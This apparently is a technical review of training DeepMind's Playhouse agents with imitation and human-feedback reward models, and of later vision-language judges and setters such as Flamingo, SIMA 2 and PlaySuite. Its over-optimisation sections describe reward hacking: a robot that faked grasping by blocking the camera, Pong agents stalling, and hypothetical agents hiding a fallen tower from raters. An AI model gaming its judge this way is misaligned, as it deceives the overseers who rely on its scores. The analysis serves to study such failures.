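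These percentages understate the gap between the agent and people. The agent failed about one request in ten (11%), while people failed about one in 25 or 30 (3% or 4%), so the agent failed roughly three times as often.

The agent was also faster than the cloned agent, both in live sessions and on the STS. The difference in live sessions was largest for instructions that involve movement. The discount should have this effect, but better aim and fewer wrong turns would save time even without an incentive to hurry. DeepMind notes that agents trained by imitation don't reliably take shortcuts or handle objects more skilfully than an average player.

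A yes/no judgment of an agent that succeeds 89% of the time carries at most 0.50 bits of information, compared with 0.88 bits for the 2021 agent, which succeeded 70% of the time. Ordinary requests were therefore becoming less useful for finding the agent's weaknesses, which is a good reason to test it on difficult scenarios as well.

### Agents trained on programmed rewards

The agent trained on programmed rewards, which did well on the six probe tasks but poorly with people, was another version of the BC+RL agent. It received the true score for each task, so errors in a reward model can't explain its poor results on the STS.

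*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* predicted in 2021 that programmed rewards would make agents less robust and less natural, partly because programmers can't anticipate every valid answer.

However, the two agents also practised on different requests. The agent with programmed rewards practised on six kinds of templated request, while the agent rewarded by the IBT model practised on thousands of requests that people had made up. The first agent's poor results with people could therefore come from practising on too few kinds of request, even if the programs had scored every attempt as a person would. Training a third agent on the same six tasks with the IBT reward could have separated these causes, but the paper describes no such experiment.

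The two causes are hard to separate in practice because the reward model, unlike a program, can produce a utility for any recorded request. The model's main advantage may be that it let the agent practise on many different requests, even if its rewards were less accurate than a program's on any one of them.

### Larger networks and smaller gains on questions

The team repeated the training with networks of 5, 18, 71 and 165 million parameters, varying the depth of the image-processing network and the width of the layers that process text and memory. In each run, the cloned agent, the reward model and the BC+RL agent were the same size.

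The BC+RL agent outperformed the cloned agent at every size on the STS and on two probe tasks, "Position" and "Colour", and its results improved with each increase in size. Performance had not levelled off at 165 million parameters, so a larger network might have done better. Because the team enlarged the agent and the reward model together, we can't tell whether the improvement came from more accurate rewards or from an agent that could make better use of them.

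Reinforcement learning improved movement more than it improved answers to questions. The paper suggests borrowing ideas from research on dialogue agents but does not explain the difference. The loss weights are one possible cause. Reinforcement learning has half the weight of cloning for movement (0.5 and 1) but only one fiftieth for language (0.1 and 5). The actual effect also depends on the size of each loss.

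Differences between the two tasks may also matter. An agent that walks past a duck can turn round and still earn the reward, and it gets feedback at many points along the way. If it answers a counting question wrongly, the single drop in utility doesn't show which number was right. To learn that, the agent has to try other answers in similar situations, but the penalty on changes to its speaking habits may discourage it from speaking more often.

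About a quarter of the STS requests are questions (counted from the published list). The rest test the skills that improved most, so the overall STS result mainly reflects those skills.

### What setter replay cannot teach

Because a replayed setter can't react, the agent gets little practice in conversation. Raters had marked useful questions as positive, so the agent may earn a reward for asking which of two balls the setter means. But unless the original solver asked the same thing, the agent gets no practice in using a reply.

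The same limitation affects corrections. A live setter who sees the agent pick up the wrong ball may type "No, the other one", but a replayed setter types this only if the original solver made a mistake at the same moment. The next request also arrives when it did in the recording, even if the agent is still busy with the previous one. The agent can practise only on requests that people have already recorded.

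### Replay compared with a learned setter

A setter that can react would avoid some of these problems. In 2021 the team called training one an exciting direction but had not yet explored it. In 2022 it trained setter agents to imitate the people who gave instructions and asked questions, using behavioural cloning. The setter had the same network design as the solver, and its weights stayed fixed while the solver practised with it.

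A useful setter must make requests that are sensible, possible in the current house and varied. The solver learns little from a request for a duck when the house has none, and it learns nothing about towers if every request is for a duck. Setter replay has all three properties because its requests come from recordings of people.

The team compared solvers trained with learned setters and with setter replay on three tests:

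| Test | Result for the solver trained with a learned setter |
|---|---|
| Live sessions | About as good as with setter replay |
| STS with challenging requests | Significantly worse |
| Earlier STS with easier requests | About as good as with setter replay |

The team added the test with easier requests after the first two results disagreed. It suspected that the challenging scenarios had caused the difference, and the third result supports this.

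One likely explanation is that a cloned setter mostly makes common requests. If only one person in 1,000 asks for three objects in ascending order, a setter that imitates people will also rarely ask for this, and may do so in rooms where it is impossible. Replay presents the same request in a room where a person thought it made sense. Ordinary live sessions contain few such requests, so the weakness would hardly affect their results.

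None of the three tests measured the main advantage a learned setter should have, its ability to respond to the solver. The STS replays its human setters too, so a solver that had learned to ask a question and use the answer would get no credit for it. Live setters could answer, but the overall success rate in live sessions combines such conversations with simple requests.

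## Two rounds of feedback on building towers

The reward model behind the 2022 agent learned from recordings of people and of agents trained only by imitation. The team then tested whether a second round of feedback, on the agent already improved by reinforcement learning, would improve it further. The experiment covered only requests to build a tower. A DeepMind chart gives a success rate of 28% for the agent trained only by imitation, 57% after one round of feedback and 72% after two. People succeeded 61% of the time.

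### Why feedback goes out of date

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have judged, so people have to keep annotating as training changes the agent.

Suppose the cloned agent usually knocks its tower over at the second block. Recordings of it will contain many collapses but hardly any four-block towers, so the reward model has little data for distinguishing a stable four-block tower from one about to fall, which becomes a problem only when the agent starts to build that high.

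A standard identity makes the point more exact. Let $d_0(x)$ be the share of the marked recordings that situation $x$ makes up, $d_1(x)$ its share of the new agent's behaviour, and $e(x)$ the size of the reward model's error there. If the recordings include every situation the new agent gets into, its average error on that agent is

$$\sum_x d_1(x)\,e(x) = \sum_x d_0(x)\,\frac{d_1(x)}{d_0(x)}\,e(x).$$

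If four-block towers make up 0.1% of the recordings and 10% of the new agent's behaviour, the model's errors in scoring them count 100 times as much as before. Reinforcement learning makes this worse by drawing the agent towards situations that the model scores highly, including those it scores too highly by mistake.

Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training, at a rate that halved whenever the number of training steps doubled. To test the effect of timing, they tried collecting them all at the beginning. A program with access to the true reward made the comparisons, so the judgments were sound. The agents still did poorly, because the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, a video game based on table tennis, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

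### The experiment

The Playhouse team collected its feedback in two large batches:

1. People gave tower-building requests to the cloned agent in 55,000 episodes. The prompt was "Ask the agent to build a tower", with some further detail, and setters chose things like which objects to use and where to build.
2. Raters marked progress and mistakes in these episodes, and the team trained a reward model on the marks.
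3. The team trained the first new agent with this reward model.
4. People gave tower-building requests to that agent in another 66,000 episodes, which raters also marked.
5. The team trained the reward model on both sets together, 121,000 episodes in all.
6. The team trained the second new agent with the updated model.

The reward model and the new agents all started from the weights of the cloned agent. Only the recordings and their marks carried over from one round to the next, so the second agent started with the cloned agent's skill at building towers rather than the first agent's.

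The restart makes the result easier to interpret. If the second agent had continued from the first one's weights, it might have done better because it had trained for longer. With the restart, the extra recordings are the most likely cause of the improvement, provided that both agents trained for a similar time, which the paper does not specify. The recordings may have helped by giving the reward model more to learn from and, if the team also used them for setter replay, by giving the agent more tower requests to practise on.

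For the test, the team made a separate Standardised Test Suite from tower episodes it had kept out of training.

| Player | Success rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned agent | 28% | 72% |
| Agent after round 1 | 57% | 43% |
| Agent after round 2 | 72% | 28% |
| People | 61% | 39% |

The second round added 15 percentage points, about half as many as the first. The rounds were closer in the share of failures they removed, with the first removing 40% and the second 35% of those that remained (calculated from the chart).

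The better agent also produced more useful recordings. If a tower takes three equally difficult placements and one mistake ruins it, an agent that completes 28% of its towers reaches the last placement in 43% of its attempts, and an agent that completes 57% reaches it in 69%. The second batch would then contain many more examples of the final step, for which the first reward model had the fewest examples to learn from.

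### Success above the human rate

People completed only 61% of these requests, compared with about 96% or 97% of ordinary ones, so building towers must be unusually hard in the Playhouse. Much of the difficulty is probably physical. Players have to line up objects using a mouse and a few keys, and a small slip can bring down the tower. The agent can adjust its movements 30 times a second, and it has probably attempted far more towers than any participant. It may therefore be more dexterous than people without understanding the requests any better, and the chart does not separate these skills.

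The comparison does show that an agent trained on people's judgments can outperform the average player. A rater can recognise a good tower without being able to build one, so training on human judgments doesn't limit the agent to human performance the way imitation and the 2020 discriminator reward do.

However, the comparison is with average players, not skilled ones, and it covers one kind of request. The paper's account of the experiment also omits the number of rated attempts, which affects how reliable the 11-point gap is. If the agent and people each made 100 attempts, the standard error of the difference would be 6.6 points, so the gap could be chance, but with 1,000 attempts each it would be 2.1 points.

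### Scores that rise faster than success

An agent trained on a learned judge may improve its score more than its real performance. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

Some of it is unavoidable, because choosing the highest-scoring attempt also selects for lucky errors. Suppose the quality of an attempt and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 100 attempts then scores about 3.5 above average, but its true quality is only about 1.8 above average, and the rest is error. True quality still rises in this example, but it can fall if the errors are larger for unusual behaviour, which a reward model has little data on.

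To measure the effect, researchers need to know the true reward, so they often use a large language model in place of people and train smaller reward models on its preferences. Gao and colleagues (2023) did this for written answers, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises the result. As training moves the policy further from its starting point, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence $K$, the true reward first rises roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, then levels off or declines.

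Aouad and colleagues investigated how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. In their theoretical model, the average gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers, and $p$ is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and carry no information about the rest. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further training can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation.

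In their experiments, a judge with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons, and a formula of this kind explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Doubling the comparisons from 150,000 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only about 3%. The law applies to feedback on the answers of one fixed policy, however, so it doesn't imply a similarly small gain from the second round in the Playhouse. That round roughly doubled the data, but the team collected the new batch from an agent that had already improved.

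Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied that situation more directly in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They repeated the cycle of feedback and training four times with a small language model, again with a larger model as the judge. After one round, the true reward collapsed when training moved the policy very far from its starting point. By the fourth round, it no longer collapsed, as long as the policy restarted from the original model each round.

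The Playhouse experiment cannot separate the benefits of more feedback and fresher feedback, because the team did not report collecting 121,000 episodes with the cloned agent alone. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that both help. A reward model trained only on the newest comparisons was clearly better than the first one, although it had no more data, and one trained on the comparisons from every round was better still.

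They also found that a policy could fail to recover if it continued from an over-optimised predecessor. Pooling the data and restarting the policy was the most reliable combination, and the Playhouse team had done both in 2022. Even so, most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Two rounds are too few to tell whether tower building would follow the same pattern.

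### Behaviour that only looks right on video

More feedback can correct a reward model whose scores differ from its raters' judgments, but it does not help when the raters are wrong, and may even reinforce the mistake.

The best-known example comes from the same research as the Pong experiment. OpenAI's announcement of that work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that the human judges watched from a single viewpoint. They approved of what they saw, so even a reward model that predicted their approval perfectly would have rewarded the trick. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

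Experiments with a simulated judge cannot detect this kind of failure because they treat the large model's verdicts as the truth. They only measure how far the reward model departs from those verdicts.

An agent in the Playhouse could also mislead raters by controlling the camera, since they watched each episode through the solver's eyes. It could look away just before a tower fell, or choose an angle from which a block beside the tower appeared to be on top of it. The reward model received the same view, so it could make the same mistake. The team does not report such behaviour, and the continued cloning probably made it less likely, since the people being imitated had no reason to hide a fallen tower.

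### How far the Playhouse results answer the objection

The main 2022 agent's modelled reward rose on held-out episodes. This is only weak evidence about over-optimisation, because an agent that had learned to exploit a flaw in the reward model could do so in a new house too.

The new human ratings are stronger evidence, because raters would have failed agents that had mainly learned to exploit errors people could notice. The success rate on towers rose in both rounds, so the training must have produced more towers that people accepted.

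But the chart gives only one result per agent, so an agent that reached 80% halfway through training and then declined to 72% would look the same as one that rose steadily to 72%. To find such a peak, the team would have to save copies of an agent at intervals, have people rate each copy, and plot the results against the distance from the cloned policy. The paper has no such plot. The closest one tracks the main agent's success at the scripted "Position" task over the course of training. The paper mentions no decline there after the initial gain, but that plot covers only one task, which is scored by a program and doesn't involve building towers.

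An overall success rate can also rise while one kind of mistake becomes more common. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies on a drawer task, using learned models to judge success from images. The policies succeeded more often, but they also failed more often by acting on the wrong object. Training with the true reward increased success without increasing these failures. Limiting how far training could change the policy would probably not have prevented the increase, because policies trained with one of the learned judges ended up about as far from the initial policy as those trained on rewards that did not have this effect.

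In the tower experiment, the failure rate fell from 72% to 28% of attempts. The published rates do not show whether any one kind of failure, such as building a neat tower from the wrong objects, became more frequent.

They also don't rule out mistakes that people miss on video, because people judged recordings in both training and testing. The main 2022 agent did well on two tests that are less prone to this problem: live sessions, where the setter could walk around the agent's work, and scripted tasks, where a program checked the positions of objects. The team reports neither test for the tower agents, although the simulator could presumably check whether each block rested on the one below.

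### One task and an unclear second one

Repeated feedback also took a lot of human time for one skill. If the tower episodes lasted five minutes, like the team's other recordings from this period, the two batches took about 10,000 hours of play, not counting the raters' time. That is 39% of the running time of the whole 2021 collection. Some of the improvement might carry over to other tasks that involve stacking or careful placement, but the team tested the agents only on towers. The team also did not establish how much data each round needs or how often to alternate between training and collecting feedback.

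The paper mentions preliminary experiments on a question task called "Name objects", but the sentence about them is incomplete and omits the result. It does link them to the finding that reinforcement learning improved movement more than answers. The sentence probably means that repeated feedback worked less well on this task, but it is unclear whether the feedback helped a little or not at all.

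## Later systems in which pretrained models judge and set tasks

The tower experiment had shown that repeated feedback takes a lot of human work. From 2023 on, researchers tried to reduce this work with vision-language models, which learn to connect images with text from large internet collections. Such a model can often recognise a duck or a shelf without training on Playhouse recordings. It might therefore need few human examples, or none, to judge an attempt, describe it or propose a new task.

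### Judging an attempt by answering a question

Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, turned the rater's job into a yes/no question about a video. They used a version of Flamingo, a vision-language model from DeepMind, with 3 billion parameters, and prepared its training examples as follows:

1. Raters watch a recorded attempt and mark when the agent succeeds, if it does. If they disagree, the majority decides whether it succeeded, and the median of their marks gives the time.
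2. Software cuts the recording into clips of about seven seconds and keeps eight images from each.
3. A template turns the request into a question, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?"
4. The correct answer is "yes" if the clip ends in a successful state and "no" otherwise.

The Playhouse examples came from 546,887 recordings of people and of agents in the Standardised Test Suite, all with requests involving movement. The new judge therefore still depended on many human ratings. Du and colleagues tested whether pretraining would help it with requests and behaviour that its training examples did not cover by comparing it with a purpose-built model that receives 32 images from the whole episode, much like the 2020 evaluation model.

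| Test (balanced accuracy) | Purpose-built model | Flamingo, trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| New recordings from the same collection | 80.6% | 83.4% |
| New agents, familiar tasks | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| New agents, new tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |

Human raters score only about 88% on this measure because they sometimes disagree with one another. Guessing scores 50%. Flamingo also scored 50% before it was trained on the ratings, so what it had learned from the internet was not enough to judge these videos.

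On familiar tasks, pretraining made little difference. The result for new agents is encouraging for reinforcement learning, because an agent's behaviour keeps changing during training. However, these agents had not been trained with the judge's judgements as their reward, so training had not pushed them towards behaviour that the judge gets wrong.

The new tasks included arranging objects in a square, while the training requests had only mentioned other shapes, such as arcs and triangles. On the new tasks, the purpose-built model did no better than guessing, and Flamingo did only slightly better. Assuming constant error rates, if an agent's true success rate rose by 10 percentage points, Flamingo's estimate of it would rise by only about 2 points, compared with 7 points for a judge with 85% accuracy.

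The method is also more likely to wrongly accept long attempts, because a "yes" for any clip makes the whole Playhouse episode count as a success. A 70-second attempt has ten clips. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of clips, and its errors are independent, it will accept about 40% of failed attempts of this length.

Du and colleagues also tested how changes in the image affected the models' judgments, using a robot arm that inserts gears of three sizes into a basket or removes them. With the usual camera, the purpose-built models scored 97% to 99%. Flamingo scored 94% to 96% at judging insertion and 82% to 87% at judging removal. When the researchers switched to a camera on the other side of the basket, the purpose-built models lost between 11 and 48 percentage points, while Flamingo lost at most 8. Flamingo lost less than 5 points when the basket contained extra objects, but the purpose-built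 models still judged removal more accurately in that test.

The researchers then used each judge to select successful human demonstrations for cloning. In tests of 100 episodes, the policy trained on Flamingo's selection inserted the large gear 30% of the time and the policy trained on the purpose-built model's selection did so 33% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. This is also a mild test, because the policies copied people and were not trained to raise a judge's score. Du and colleagues call for closer study of false positives and false negatives before anyone uses such a judge as a reward model.

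### Labelling what the agent did

A failed attempt at one task can still be a good example of another. If an agent is supposed to lift a plane but lifts a banana, the recording shows how to lift a banana. Hindsight experience replay, a 2017 method, reuses such attempts by replacing the original goal with one the agent achieved. For agents that follow language, something has to write the new instruction. In *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*, Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023) used a version of Flamingo with 80 billion parameters to write these instructions, without training it on the Playhouse.

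They first cloned an agent from the Playhouse recordings, leaving out every episode that mentioned one of ten test objects, such as a plane, a racket or a pear. The agent could lift things but did not know these words. The rest of the experiment had three steps:

1. The agent makes about 10,000 attempts at "Lift an object" in a room that contains all ten.
2. Flamingo receives the last image of each attempt with the question "What is this object?", and software puts "Lift a" in front of the answer.
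3. The agent trains by cloning on the last five seconds of its own attempts, paired with the new instructions.

Before this training, the agent lifted the requested object 7.1% of the time, slightly less than the 10% expected by chance. Afterwards, it succeeded 64.4% of the time. When trained with perfect labels from the simulator instead, it reached 97.9%, so most of the remaining failures came from Flamingo's labels.

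No one had to caption Playhouse images for this, whereas the earlier experiment with drums used 78,000 human captions. The researchers could also teach the agents something different by changing the question. In a room with five objects in five colours, they labelled the same attempts once by the object's name and once by its colour. Agents trained on the name labels succeeded 83.0% of the time, and those trained on the colour labels succeeded 80.6% of the time.

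The wording caused more trouble when the researchers tried to teach the agent the difference between food and toys. Flamingo often classified the food as a toy, understandably, since the carrots and bananas in the Playhouse look like toy food. The agent succeeded only 60.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. Success rose to 82.8% after the researchers gave Flamingo example images of two foods and two toys to show how the words applied in the Playhouse.

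Sumers and colleagues also found that more accurate labels can produce a worse agent. Giving Flamingo 32 example images of the ten objects raised the share of correct labels from 54.7% to 77.2% but lowered the agent's success rate from 64.4% to 52.9%. This happened because the examples led Flamingo to guess among the ten objects, so a wrong label taught the agent to lift a pear when someone asked for a carrot. Without the examples, wrong labels usually named none of the ten objects and so taught the agent little about them.

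The researchers therefore distinguished accuracy from precision:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{correct labels}}{\text{all attempts}},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct labels}}{\text{labels that name a test object}}.$$

Precision, which leaves out irrelevant labels, predicted the agent's success across the ten objects much better than accuracy did. If 55 of 100 labels are correct, 5 name the wrong test object and 40 are irrelevant, accuracy is 55% but precision is 92%. If 77 are correct and 23 name the wrong object, both are 77%. When the researchers discarded the half of the labels in which Flamingo was least confident, the agent trained on labels made with examples improved from 52.9% to 78.6%, so an automatic labeller that can skip uncertain cases is more useful than one that must label everything.

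Relabelling in this form can't replace people's demonstrations. The agent copies its own movements, so it learns new words for things it can already do but does not become more skilful. A label based on the last image also misses how the agent carried out the action, such as whether it knocked over a lamp on the way.

### SIMA 2 and programmed checks

In 2024 DeepMind presented SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), which learned from annotated recordings of people playing many 3D games. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a successor built on Gemini, DeepMind's family of large models for text, images and video. The Playhouse is one of the successor's ten training environments. The paper cites the 2020 Playroom work for this environment but does not cite the 2022 work on human feedback, so there is no documented evidence that SIMA 2's reward model drew on the IBT reward model.

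Human gameplay still makes up most of SIMA 2's training data. In some recordings, a setter gives instructions to a solver, but the setter now watches the solver's game instead of having an avatar in it. In others, one person plays freely and describes their actions afterwards. Gemini Pro, a larger model, wrote additional reasoning and dialogue for a relatively small number of good examples.

The recordings were necessary because pretraining on internet data had not taught the models to play. Without training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite, the model on which SIMA 2 is based, succeeded at 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks, and Gemini Pro succeeded at 7.0%. As in 2020, the agent therefore had to learn by imitation before it was competent enough to learn from feedback.

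After imitation, the SIMA Team trained the agent by reinforcement learning with programmed rewards, the method the Playroom team had ruled out for open-ended requests. Participants explored the games and suggested most of the tasks, and programs checked whether the agent had completed them. This works because the team kept only tasks that a program could check. In its tests on commercial games, for example, programs read the text that appears on the screen when a player collects an item, but no such text appears when a player puts a ball close to a box.

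SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA's success rate, both on tasks that programs checked and on tasks that people judged. The agents differ in base model, data and training, so the improvement can't be attributed to the programmed rewards alone. But the result shows that an agent trained partly on programmed rewards can also do well with human judges, which the 2022 agent that practised on six scripted tasks did not.

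### Gemini as setter and judge

For a new game, nobody has recorded demonstrations or written checks. The SIMA Team therefore tested whether the agent could improve there with Gemini in the roles of setter and rater. It used ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, which it had kept out of the earlier training. The cycle runs as follows:

1. A Gemini model receives the current situation and proposes a task that the agent can probably complete from there.
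2. The agent attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100, following written criteria. These cover whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
4. The agent trains on its scored attempts, and the cycle starts again.

People still influence the scores, because the team adjusted the written criteria until the scores agreed with human comparisons of a small set of attempts. The table compares these arrangements with those of 2022.

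| Role | 2022 Playhouse agent | SIMA 2, main training | SIMA 2, practice in a new game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting tasks | People, through replayed recordings | Mostly people | Gemini, or people for a fixed set of tasks |
| Demonstrating | People | People, with some text by Gemini | Nobody |
| Judging | A network trained on 5.1 million human marks | Programs | Gemini, with criteria adjusted to human comparisons |

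A setter that proposes tasks during play avoids some of the limits of setter replay. It can change the task in response to what the agent has just done and concentrate on skills with low scores. People can also tell it what the agent should practise. In ASKA, the agent was initially bad at using the crafting menu but learned to use it after the setter gave it many crafting-menu tasks.

The judge gives less detailed feedback than the IBT model did, because one score for a whole attempt doesn't show which moments were good or bad. But a single score is also less likely to penalise a useful detour.

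The agent first practised on a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. It initially scored at least 50 on less than a quarter of them. After several rounds it did so on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people with at least several hours' experience of the game. But these scores came from the same Gemini judge that supplied the training signal, and the paper gives no figure for how often that judge agrees with people. As with the 2022 reward model, a rising score could partly reflect the judge's errors, so the result is weak evidence that the agent had surpassed experienced players.

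A second test in ASKA is more convincing. After the agent had practiced on tasks from the Gemini setter, people instructed it step by step through the game's sequence of buildings and tools. It got much further than it had before the practice and built a shelter within an hour. The game itself determines whether a shelter has been built, so a lenient judge could not have produced this result.

The team also used Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates realistic 3D scenes which respond to a player's controls. The agent practised in urban scenes, mostly on finding its way to things, and its scores rose by 25 points or more on many tasks. Scores also rose on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. Genie 3 has no programmed list of objects to check these scores against, so human ratings would be especially useful.

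### Milestone scoring in 2026

More recent work shows more clearly how closely automatic judges agree with people. *PlaySuite* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 openly available models on 5,734 independent video games. No one could write a separate check for each game, so a video model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged the recordings. The researchers used its verdicts only for testing.

They did not ask the judge how well the agent had played. It receives one image per second and reports whether certain events are visible, with a time for each. It has to answer "no" when uncertain. A fixed rule then turns the events into one of five levels:

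| Level | Visible evidence |
|---|---|
| 4, Completed | A victory screen or the closing credits |
| 3, Substantial | A completed objective, or both kinds of evidence for level 2 |
| 2, Partial | A new area or a higher score |
| 1, Minimal | The player clearly controls the game and does at least two different things |
| 0, None | None of the above |

Like the 2022 marks, these milestones record progress within an episode, and raters can agree on them more easily than on a general grade. But the judge does not have to interpret a request to recognize them, because a higher score is progress in almost any game. In the Playhouse, moving a duck is progress only if somebody asked for it.

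To check the judge, six people rated 60 recordings without knowing which model had played. The judge's rating was within one level of a person's in 90.4% of comparisons, and two people's ratings were within one level of each other in 93.0%. These percentages are less impressive if most of the recordings showed low levels of progress. On the larger collection of games, the best agent without a record of its earlier moves reached level 2 or higher in only 19.5% of runs. If the 60 recordings were similar, a judge that always answered "Minimal" would be within one level at least 80% of the time.

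Varghese and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled at random among the recordings. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.624 among the six people and fell to 0.605 when the researchers added the judge as a seventh rater.

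The small drop understates the difference between the judge and the people, because 15 of the 21 pairs among the seven raters contain only people. If the expected disagreement stayed the same, the judge's agreement with people would be about 0.56. The judge agreed with people somewhat less than they agreed with one another, but people also disagreed considerably among themselves.

Agreement with people also depends on which model is the judge. A larger Qwen model's judgments were within one level of people's 91.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% and 81.2% for two models from other developers. The weaker of those two has 31 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the standard judge, so size does not reliably predict a judge's quality.

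The judge saves a lot of human work. On one graphics processor, it handled about 277 five-minute recordings, or 23 hours of play, per hour. At that speed it could process 364,690 episodes, the number the raters marked in 2022, in about 1,300 processor-hours. However, it would list general game events, while the human marks showed whether the solver was doing what the setter had asked.

### Errors shared by judge and agent

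Cheap judgments make it possible to practise far more tasks than people could rate, but the judge is least reliable on new tasks, where its help would be most valuable. The damage also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of successes and $f$ of failures, the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded is

$$\frac{tp}{tp+f(1-p)}.$$

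Suppose a beginner succeeds 20% of the time and the judge is equally likely to misjudge a success or a failure. With the 85% accuracy that Flamingo reached on familiar Playhouse tasks, 59% of the accepted attempts are real successes. With the 59.3% accuracy it reached on new tasks, only 27% are, so training only on accepted attempts barely improves the data. Newer judges are probably better than Flamingo was in 2023, but the SIMA Team's paper does not give the error rates needed to do this calculation for ASKA.

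The formula also assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the agent's, which is doubtful when both come from the same pretrained model. Suppose the agent confuses a food silo with a rain collector in 10% of its attempts. A judge that independently makes the same mistake 10% of the time would wrongly approve about 1% of all attempts. If the judge has inherited exactly the same confusion, it would wrongly approve all 10%, and training would make the mistake more common. Collecting more attempts or rerunning the judge would not fix this.

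SIMA 2 is exposed to this risk because its agent, setter and judge all derive from Gemini. The setter may add to the problem by rarely proposing tasks that involve things Gemini does not recognise. In PlaySuite, the judge and several of the tested agents are Qwen models. A Qwen model did best when the agents had no record of earlier moves, but Google's Gemma did best when they had one, so the judge does not obviously favour Qwen models. The researchers do not report testing this directly.

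Shared errors were also possible in 2022. The IBT reward model started from the weights of a cloned agent, so both could have had trouble telling the same two toys apart. But the reward model also learned from a large number of human marks, which could correct such a confusion. Gemini's criteria were supported by only a small set of human comparisons.

One precaution is to keep the model that measures the final result separate from the one that helps produce it. In *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (2026), one agent writes browser games and another plays them and lists what needs fixing. A third model, which takes no part in these revisions, scores the games. The researchers also compared its scores with people's scores for all 200 games in their test. This comparison is useful because a separate judge can still share errors with the other models if they learned from similar data.

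People can check a model that acts as a judge with much less work than it would take to judge every attempt themselves. By rating 400 randomly chosen attempts, they can estimate how often the judge agrees with them, with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. They would have to repeat this after each round of training, using attempts by the newest agent. For SIMA 2, a sample of this size from the final round in ASKA would help to show whether the agent's higher scores reflected better play.
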